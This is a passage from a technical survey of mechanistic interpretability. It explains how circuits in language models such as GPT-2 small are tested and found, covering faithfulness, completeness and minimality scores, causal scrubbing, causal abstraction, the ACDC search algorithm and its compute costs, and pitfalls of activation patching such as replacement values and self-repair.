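If repetition marks "John" as the wrong answer, as this account claims, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. After the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about "John" instead brought the rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. Still, the prediction concerned the model's behaviour on new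 inputs, and testing it required no patching.

### Three tests of a circuit

Finding 26 heads with measurable effects doesn't show that they form the circuit, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. All three require running a circuit on its own, which means replacing the output of every head outside it. Setting those outputs to zero gave noisy results, probably because later components depend on a typical level of input. The researchers instead used each head's average output over the corrupted prompts, computed separately for each template. This keeps what the prompts share, such as the grammar, and removes what varies, such as the names. Averaging over the clean prompts would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task.

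Here $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(C)$ is the circuit's average logit difference. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with a further set of heads $K$ removed.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform like the whole model, so that

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

is small. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference of 3.56. This test rules out circuits that lack something indispensable. It doesn't rule out useless extra parts, since the whole model passes perfectly, and it doesn't rule out omissions where the model has spares. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters, in which any majority is enough to settle the result. With five voters, ten different circuits of three would be equally faithful.

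The formula also compares averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 1.5 on one and 5.5 on the other. The circuit is wrong by 2 on both prompts, but its faithfulness gap is zero because its average is also 3.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measuring the error on each prompt before averaging.

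*Completeness* is meant to catch missing spares. It requires

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

to be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. In other words, damage to the circuit should have the same effect as the same damage to the model. Recall the adding network whose output is the larger of two units that hold the same number. A circuit with only unit 1 is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is unit 1, nothing remains of the circuit, whereas the model still works through unit 2. The gap exposes the omission.

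With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets $K$, so the researchers tested a sample. Random sets gave small gaps, as did sets made up of all the heads of one type. The researchers also ran a greedy search, which repeatedly drew a random sample of heads and removed the one that changed the circuit's score most. It found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails the test in its strict form. These sets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

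They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers or the three less clear-cut heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the larger circuit's. It did much worse on completeness when tested on random sets of heads and on whole head types, though the greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps for both circuits. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes all the relevant heads.

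*Minimality* rules out passengers. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads such that

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is needed because removing one of several interchangeable heads may change nothing until the others have gone. With the two other duplicate-token heads already removed, for example, removing head 0.1 lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a change worth 37% of the model's total. Every head passed, but the bar was low. Removing the backup head 9.0 took the score only from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the total, and only after the researchers had removed a large group of other heads. A head needs just one favourable $K$ to pass, and the researcher is free to look for it.

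*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. The indirect-object circuit has nevertheless become a standard reference for scoring automatic search methods.

### Causal scrubbing

If someone shuffled the labels in the table of head types, for example by calling the name movers "induction heads", all three scores would stay the same, because they depend on which heads are in the circuit, not on how they are labeled. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues make the more general point that tests of this kind suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes.

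Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing as an alternative. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) defines a hypothesis as three things: the network's computational graph, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a map from the simpler graph's nodes to nodes in the network's graph. If the interpretation is right, any two inputs that give a node in the simpler graph the same value should produce interchangeable activations at the matching node in the network. The hypothesis therefore specifies which activations an experimenter should be able to swap without harming performance.

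Their example is a model that takes three numbers and has activations A, B and C, which feed into a fourth, D. The hypothesis is that A tests whether the first number is above 3, B tests whether the second is, D is true if either test succeeds, and C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter may replace A's value with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both inputs. The same replacement isn't allowed for B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. C's value may come from any input.

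The algorithm makes all the permitted kinds of swap in one run, working back from the output. A run on (5, 6, 7) might go like this:

1. D should be true, so pick another input at random for which it is also true, such as (8, 0, 4). There A is true and B is false.
2. For A, pick any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, pick any input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (7, 2, 5). For C, pick any input.
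3. A supposedly depends only on the first number, so keep the 4 and draw the other two numbers it receives from yet another input. Do the same for B, keeping the 2.

D now receives a combination of activations that may never have occurred together, and none of them comes from (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is correct, the model's average performance over many such runs should be about the same as before. In a faithfulness test, by contrast, the experimenter replaces only the activations outside the circuit, and the components inside it compute as usual.

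The interchange test on the adding network makes the contrast concrete. As before, the run is on (1, 2, 3), where the output is 6, and the question is whether one location holds the sum of the first two inputs or only the first:

| Value taken from | Output if the location holds the sum | Output if it holds only the first number |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | $9+3=12$ | $4+2+3=9$ |
| (0, 3, 8) | $3+3=6$ | $0+2+3=5$ |

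The first row tests importance. The output changes in both cases, so the location matters whichever description is right. The second row is a scrubbing test. The first two numbers again add up to 3, so the output should stay at 6, which it does only if the interpretation is correct. Wang and colleagues ran a small version of the second test on the duplicate-token and induction heads. If these heads pass on only a position, swapping in their outputs from a sentence with different names in the same places should not lower the logit difference. The difference fell by less than 8% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads.

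Redwood Research tried the full method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On their scale, 100% is the model's normal loss (its average error) and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled. One version of the hypothesis described three heads that feed the output and explained where two of them get their information. It recovered 88% of the performance. A version that explained this only for the third head recovered 84%, and one that explained it for all three recovered 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, up to 51 different inputs in one run here, so it has more chances to be wrong.

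The result for induction heads was more damaging, because many researchers thought they understood these heads. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the standard account combines a previous-token head and an induction head, as described above. On text where induction should help, that hypothesis recovered 35% of the performance. It recovered 86% after Redwood Research let the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more of the first layer's output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined a similar model with path patching, on ordinary web text and with a stricter measure that doesn't let errors cancel. The simple account explained 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect, and an expanded one explained 73.5%. One of the heads also favoured any word that had appeared before, whether or not the preceding words matched. The percentages are not comparable between the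 studies, but in neither did the simple account fully explain what these heads do.

It's unclear how high a score should be. Some months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, admitted in a comment that he was confused about what the percentages meant, and especially about whether a middling score means an explanation is mostly right or basically wrong. Shlegeris later wrote that the team had abandoned interpretability research because of the negative results, and described the results for the indirect-object circuit as mediocre. Another commenter reported that explanations of a toy model for modular arithmetic held up well.

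A good score doesn't prove the hypothesis either. If two features always occur together in the dataset, scrubbing can't tell which one an activation represents. A hypothesis can also score better because it leaves something out. If it omits the negative name movers, scrubbing replaces their activations with random ones, so they no longer work against the right answer, and this can hide other mistakes. Vague hypotheses also pass more easily. An interpretation of a sorting model with a single node that sorts the list will pass whichever algorithm the model uses. One that breaks quicksort into separate steps will fail on a model that uses merge sort, as a commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out. The same commenter suggests treating causal scrubbing as a way to compute an especially aggressive prediction from a hypothesis.

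### Causal abstraction

Path patching, the circuit tests and causal scrubbing each compare the network with something simpler. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide a general theory of such comparisons, which grew out of the interchange interventions of 2020 and 2021. It relates a low-level causal model $\mathcal{L}$, here the network, to a high-level one $\mathcal{H}$, here the algorithm that supposedly explains it. A map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

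$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)=\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)},$$

where the subscript stands for the result of running the model under that intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

The first row of the adding-network table is a test of this kind. Inserting the value from (4, 5, 6) corresponds to setting the algorithm's intermediate sum to 9, so the network and the algorithm should both output 12. Causal scrubbing uses only swaps like the one in the second row, which leave the algorithm's variables unchanged, so the predicted output never changes. It is strict because it makes many swaps at once. Geiger and colleagues observe that it intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed circuit.

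The theory also shows how little an ordinary circuit claim asserts. In Geiger and colleagues' formulation, the claim's high-level model has three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the experimenter has cut the connections outside the circuit. The claim holds if and only if the behaviour survives when those connections are cut. No variable represents a repeated name or a position, so Wang and colleagues' 87% is evidence about the set of heads. Their account of pointers rests on the separate experiments with altered sentences. In the theory, path patching is a nested interchange intervention, where one patched run supplies the receiver's value for another. Geiger and colleagues note that simpler versions freeze nothing. Two studies that report path patching may therefore have measured different routes.

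## Automatic circuit search and what it costs

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which connections to patch next, which took judgement and a lot of time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The researcher still chooses the task, the prompts, the metric and how finely to divide the model.

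### How ACDC works

ACDC starts with the whole graph and removes edges one at a time. A removed edge stays in the network but carries its corrupted value from then on.

1. Run the corrupted prompts and cache every activation.
2. Start at the output. For one of the edges leading into it, run the clean prompts with that edge corrupted, along with any edges already removed.
3. If the output barely changes, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it. Repeat for the other edges into the output.
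4. Move back to the next component and test its incoming edges in the same way, until none are left.

To decide what counts as "barely", the researcher sets a threshold $\tau$. Let $G$ be the whole model, $H$ the graph that remains so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same graph without the edge under test. ACDC removes the edge if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau,$$

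where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the prompts. The procedure is a form of noising. It is also joint patching, because each test includes every earlier removal. Near the end of a run, thousands of edges are corrupted at once.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. Conmy and colleagues tested this on a four-layer model that fills in argument names in Python documentation. ACDC kept 258 of 1,377 edges at a threshold of 0.005, and the circuit's divergence from the model was 0.33. Raising the threshold to 0.095 left 34 edges and increased the divergence to 1.2. The algorithm has no criterion for choosing between these circuits.

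The rule limits each increase in divergence but not the total, so small increases can add up. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009 all pass a threshold of 0.01, but together they raise it by 9. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models, a family of open language models, using a task where the model copies a token from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, they chose a threshold of 0.00063 and got a circuit with a divergence of 0.50, about 800 times the threshold. Their paper states the rule as a limit on the total divergence, but these numbers suggest that the code limits each increase. They also found that raising or lowering the threshold by one step on their grid, a factor of 2.5, changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

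When components can substitute for each other, the order in which ACDC tests them affects which ones it keeps. In the earlier OR network, whose output is $\max(a,b)$, if ACDC tests $a$ first, the output stays at 1, so it removes $a$. Removing $b$ would now lower the output to 0, so it keeps $b$. If it tests $b$ first, it keeps $a$ instead. Conmy and colleagues confirmed on a toy transformer that ACDC finds only one input to an OR gate. That is still better than noising each component separately, which finds neither.

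By default they tested later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. On an induction task they got better results by testing lower-numbered heads first. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so an arbitrary choice affects which circuit the search finds.

The prompts also affect the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with fresh prompts of the same kind, the circuits shared an average of only 38.5% of their combined edges in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, compared with 79.5% in the smallest model. Much of this variation made little difference to performance. In every model but the smallest, the edges that recurred across most of the conditions tested recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A single run is therefore poor evidence that any particular edge belongs to the mechanism.

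### Recovering circuits found by hand

The best-known ACDC result is on the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small completes the year with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found a circuit for this by hand. The metric is the probability of the numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest. The corrupted prompts use a starting year ending in 01, which rules out almost no completions.

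Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and that earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC's circuit included all five types of component in the hand-found circuit. But the hand-found circuit, as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only 26% of them at this threshold. Some of the missing edges may not matter, because the choice of edges in the hand-found circuit is partly a convention. Conmy and colleagues left out some groups of connections that the original diagram implied, because including them would have more than doubled the circuit's size.

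To compare methods without depending on one threshold, they ran ACDC at many thresholds. For each, they calculated the share of reference edges it found and the share of other edges it wrongly included. Plotting the first against the second gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. They joined the points pessimistically, which lowers the scores somewhat. The table gives ACDC's scores on three tasks with hand-found circuits, first in the standard setup and then with one choice changed:

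| Task | Standard: divergence, corrupted values | Task's own metric instead of divergence | Zeros instead of corrupted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

In the standard setup, ACDC beat both rival methods on all three tasks, where the better rival scored 0.937, 0.806 and 0.823. With the tasks' own metrics, ACDC lost to at least one rival on both the Greater-Than and indirect-object tasks. The run that found the 68 edges used the task's own metric, so ACDC's most quoted success comes from a setup that did badly across thresholds. On two small models with known circuits built in, ACDC found the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros but not when it patched in corrupted values, which is the opposite of the pattern in the table.

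On the indirect-object task, one run of ACDC kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. It missed the negative name movers, which a search that rewards good performance is unlikely to keep. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges, including some to the negative heads, but it also kept several heads that the original study had not reported.

Conmy and colleagues caution that the hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones. For the indirect-object task, they built the reference by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next group of the published diagram, which gave 1,041 edges. Many of those edges count as correct because the diagram links their groups, although no one tested them individually.

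### Counting the forward passes

To patch $n$ components separately on $k$ pairs of prompts, a researcher needs one patched forward pass per component per pair, plus the clean and corrupted runs for each pair:

$$\text{forward passes}=k(n+2)\approx kn.$$

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also describe the compute required as linear in the numbers of components and prompts. ACDC follows the same formula, with edges in place of components.

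The figure of 32,000 edges follows from the residual stream. Each layer of GPT-2 small adds 13 components, 12 heads and an MLP, so a head in layer $\ell$, counting from zero, can receive the embedding and the outputs of $13\ell$ earlier components. It receives them separately for its queries, keys and values, so the heads have

$$3\times12\times\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(1+13\ell)=31{,}320$$

incoming edges. The MLPs have 1,014 and the final output has 157. A further 432 connect each head's queries, keys and values to its own output, for a total of 32,923. With 100 pairs of prompts, testing 32,000 edges takes 3.2 million forward passes.

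Patching whole heads takes much less compute. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Patching each of them on 100 pairs takes 102,400 passes, which is feasible. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses exact patching of heads in this model and others as the standard for judging estimates that need less compute. But the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Even without separating queries, keys and values, the same count gives Llama-3.1-8B about 543,000 edges, so 100 pairs would take about 54 million passes.

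Finer divisions of the model raise the cost further. Patching a head at one token position at a time multiplies the count by the length of the prompt:

| What the researcher patches | Number | Passes for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 14,400 |
| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| Neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 1.4 million |
| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B, at each of 15 positions | 15,360 | 1.5 million |
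| Edges in GPT-2 small | about 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| Neurons in Chinchilla 70B, at each of 1,024 positions | 2.7 billion | 270 billion |

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give the last count in *AtP* and use it to argue for estimating the effects from gradients instead. At a thousand passes a second, an optimistic rate for a model with 70 billion parameters, a single pair of prompts would take a month.

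Zhang and colleagues say patching takes the most compute when applied to sparse features, such as those from a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder can have far more features than the layer has neurons. Most are inactive on any given prompt, and a feature that is zero on both prompts of a pair needs no patch, because swapping it would change nothing. This leaves fewer features to patch for each pair, but there can still be many connections between them to test. If 1,000 features are active in each of two layers, there are a million possible edges between them.

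Running many patches in a batch, or recomputing only the layers after the patch, saves time but doesn't change how running time scales. Zhang and colleagues took about 16 seconds to run exact patching on 2,416 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, using one indirect-object prompt. At that rate, all 14,336 neurons in the layer would take about 97 seconds, and 100 prompts would take 2.7 hours.

ACDC is also harder to run in parallel. The runs in a sweep of separate patches don't depend on each other's results, so a researcher can spread them over any number of machines. In ACDC, each test depends on which edges earlier tests removed, so only the prompts within a test can run in parallel.

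Conmy and colleagues needed 8 minutes on one A100 GPU for an indirect-object run with 50 examples and undivided heads. Some runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, report that their method takes 5 seconds on the same task. It needs only one forward pass because it scores each edge by how much the edge's vector contributes to the sum it enters. The two methods measure different things, since Conmy and colleagues' method scores an edge by the effect of intervening on it.

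Total compute also depends on the number of searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied models with between 1,324 and 80,581 edges, and their full pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours, or a month on one GPU. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compares circuits for 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2B, which has over 79,000 edges. Exact patching with 100 pairs for each kind would take about 506 million passes.

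### Why testing one at a time is a shortcut

All these counts assume that the researcher tests components or edges one at a time. But a circuit is a set of components, and $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2.2\times10^{43}$ subsets, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about $7\times10^{26}$ years. If the effects simply added up, 144 separate measurements would determine the effect of every subset. The minimum and maximum examples show that even the effects of two components may not add up. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of heads, but would miss any effect that requires three.

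ACDC patches edges jointly, but it tries only one sequence of edge subsets. In GPT-2 small, it tests at most 32,923 of the $2^{32{,}923}$ possible circuits, and it never restores an edge it has removed.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that shows what such a path can miss. A network receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has six components with the values

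$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six values with $\oplus$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1\oplus x_2$, so the output is $x_2$. A search that removes one component at a time can drop the sixth, but removing any of the other five gives a wrong output for some input. The search therefore stops with five components, whatever order it tries them in. The first component alone would be enough, but the search would have to remove components in pairs to reach it.

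Hadad and colleagues call a circuit *locally minimal* if removing any single part breaks it, *subset-minimal* if removing any group of parts breaks it, and *cardinally minimal* if no smaller circuit works. The five-component circuit is only locally minimal. In general, one pass through the graph does not guarantee even local minimality, because a part needed early in the pass may become removable later. Repeating the pass until no more parts can be removed takes up to about $n^2$ tests, or roughly a billion for the edges of GPT-2 small, and each test runs on every prompt.

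### How hard the exact problem is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that there is probably no algorithm that finds the smallest circuit in every network without trying every subset. They study multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. In their patching problem, we are given an input $y$, a set of other inputs and a limit $k$. We have to find at most $k$ neurons such that copying their activations from the run on $y$ into the run on each of the other inputs produces the output for $y$.

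Checking a proposed set takes only one patched run per input, but finding one is NP-complete. Nobody knows how to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If one of them has a polynomial-time algorithm, they all do, and most computer scientists believe that none does.

Finding a circuit remains difficult even when the search is limited to small ones. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, which a researcher could test one by one, but about 770 trillion sets of ten. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general, even for shallow networks. They also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation, including one that always finds a set at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest.

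An easier version of the problem is to find a working circuit and one part whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal and show how to find one quickly. Removing components one at a time in a fixed order must break a working circuit at some step, because the full network works and the empty one does not. A binary search finds such a step in about $\log_2 n$ tests for $n$ components, or 16 for the edges of GPT-2 small. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal, though it may contain thousands of useless parts. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC gives interesting results because it is well suited to this easier problem, and that this also explains why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts.

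These worst-case results mean that no fast algorithm works for every network, if the standard assumptions hold. The proofs rely on networks that encode problems already known to be hard. A network trained on text may be much easier to search, for instance if most of its components have no effect on the task and the rest act almost independently. Satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true, is also NP-complete, yet software often solves large practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit problems into satisfiability problems to use the same software.

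The proofs also concern exact requirements. Researchers usually accept a circuit whose output is close to the model's and don't insist on the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues leave the effect of allowing approximate outputs to future work. They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easy, but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree, and often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That evidence is indirect, since methods can also disagree because they use different metrics or replacement values, as ACDC's scores show.

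## Where patching results can mislead

A patched run shows exactly what the network does when one activation is set to a given value. Researchers usually want to infer more, such as how much a component contributes in an unmodified run or where to edit a model to change its behaviour. These inferences rest on assumptions that the patched run doesn't test. Since 2023, several studies have tested those assumptions separately, with mixed results.

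### The replacement value

Patching replaces an activation's original value with another. Removing the original value and inserting the new one can each affect the output, but researchers tend to attribute the whole effect to the removal.

The replacement may be zero, the component's average over many prompts, its value on a randomly chosen prompt (a resampled value), or its value on a matched corrupted prompt. To see how much the choice can matter, suppose a component outputs 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, and the rest of the network squares that number, so the network normally outputs 1 or 9.

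| Replacement | Output | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $(1^2+9^2)/2=41$ |
| Value from a random prompt | 1 or 9 | $(0^2+8^2)/2=32$ |
| Average value, 2 | 4 | $(3^2+5^2)/2=17$ |
| Best constant, $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ | 5 | $(4^2+4^2)/2=16$ |

All four replacements remove the same information, because none depends on the prompt the network is processing. Yet the measured damage ranges from 16 to 41.

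Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two sources of damage. (Ablation is the general term for disabling a component by replacing its value.) *Deletion* is the loss of what the component's own value conveyed about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the new value, which may make the network treat the prompt as a different one, or may conflict with other activations and produce a state the network never met in training. To reduce spoofing as far as possible, they replace the component $A$ with the constant that does the least harm,

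$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(M_{A=a}(x),\,M(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_{A=a}(x)$ is its output with $A$ set to $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average over the values it might take, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any damage beyond this minimum must therefore come from spoofing. In the example, that is 25 of the 41 for zero and 16 of the 32 for a resampled value.

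In GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task, the excess was much larger. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 17.7% of the loss with a resampled value and 33.0% of the loss with the average. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the loss from a zero patch was damage caused by the zero itself. Values from matched corrupted prompts added much less excess loss, with a median ratio of 88.9%. The choice of replacement value also affected which components looked important. The ranking by best constants had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking by corrupted values, but only 0.590 with the ranking by zeros.

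The best constant has drawbacks too. It may be a value that the component never produces, like $\sqrt5$ in the example, and Li and Janson accept that it may still convey misleading information. (Researchers run a similar risk when they optimise which directions within an activation to patch.) Patching in the best constant shows how well the model could do a task without the component, whereas patching in a corrupted value shows whether the component carries the difference between two prompts.

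### Noise and off-distribution activations

An activation is off-distribution if it is unlike those the model produces on ordinary text. A model's response to such an activation may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda looked for this problem in causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt with random noise. In GPT-2 XL, they found that the peak effect of the middle MLP layers on factual recall was two to five times as high when they used noise as when they swapped in a similar name.

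They then examined the indirect-object circuit under both kinds of corruption. In the normal run, the name movers give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to "John" in the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" instead made the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference in the swapped run (a normalised score of 1.04), but only about half of it in the noisy run (0.49). The same heads therefore look about half as important under noise, probably because the noise also disrupts other inputs to the name movers. Noise even made one of the duplicate-token heads, which normally helps, appear to work against the right answer.

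Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping tokens gave sharper peaks than adding noise. Swapping also requires choosing which tokens to swap. When they corrupted only the second "John", they missed most of the three name movers, but when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", nearly every combination of method and metric found them all.

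### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The same choices arise when researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by replacing everything outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) varied this test on the indirect-object circuit, which had scored 87% in the original study, while keeping the circuit fixed. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Replacing activations at every token position gave lower scores than leaving the circuit's heads intact at the positions where they supposedly act. Cutting individual edges gave higher scores than replacing whole heads. Some versions scored above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did. Others scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name higher.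 The version closest to the original hypothesis, which cut edges at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The score also depended on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences over all prompts before computing the percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's own logit difference on those prompts was close to zero.

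Different replacement values can define different tasks, so some of this variation is more than measurement error. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its circuit is known in advance. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries the input to an attention head that uses only the tokens' positions. Those positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching in a corrupted value doesn't change anything the head uses, and the edge is unnecessary. Patching in zeros erases the positions, which makes the edge necessary.

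This explains why ACDC had recovered the two built-in circuits perfectly only with zeros. The reference circuits included every edge needed under zeros, but the other searches had used corrupted values. When Miller and colleagues used the edges needed under corrupted values as the reference instead, ACDC and two rival methods all recovered them perfectly. The two references differ in whether they include working out a token's position as part of the task. The prompts alone don't settle whether it is, so neither reference is wrong.

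For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest patching in averages over similar prompts if the circuit should cover only the choice between names, and zeros if it should also include the mechanism that determines that a name is needed. Li and Janson's results are a reason to be wary of using zeros, since a zero patch does so much damage of its own. An average over unrelated text would also remove the information that a name is needed, perhaps with less disruption.

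Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the replacement method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Their software therefore reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness score. This reveals disagreements, but researchers still have to decide which version of the task they mean.

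### When later components compensate

Even with a good replacement value, a small effect doesn't prove that a component has a small role. In the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the backup name movers take over when the regular ones are disabled, so the effect of disabling only the regular ones is smaller than their contribution in a normal run.

One way to detect compensation is to compare a component's direct effect on a logit (its own term in the sum) with the total effect that patching measures, which includes the response of every later component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as self-repair:

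$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text removes that contribution. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later computation has made up three-fifths of the loss, and self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

McGrath and colleagues made this comparison on 1,209 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They expected patching a layer to do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect, because later layers would also lose a useful input, but for most layers and prompts it did less. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Compensation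 was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so patching would show only about 30% of the loss.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. But this version of Chinchilla was trained without it, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

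Some of the compensation came from late MLP layers rather than from backups. These layers often lower the score of the token that the model favours, and they lowered it less when McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that promoted the token. At layer 23 of 32, this accounted for almost all of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda describe a simple case in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

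If a backup takes over, the small effect understates what the first component was contributing. If the later component was already cancelling most of that contribution in the normal run, $0.3x$ is a fair measure of the first component's net effect. A single patch can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to check whether the later component was already active in the normal run.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

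Rushing and Nanda also tested single heads on a million tokens of the text used to train Pythia-1B, and repeated the test on other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction would work. On some tokens, removing a head that had been promoting the right answer even raised that answer's score.

To their surprise, part of the repair came from normalisation. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to some $S'$ and everything that remains is scaled up. If the head feeds only into the final sum,

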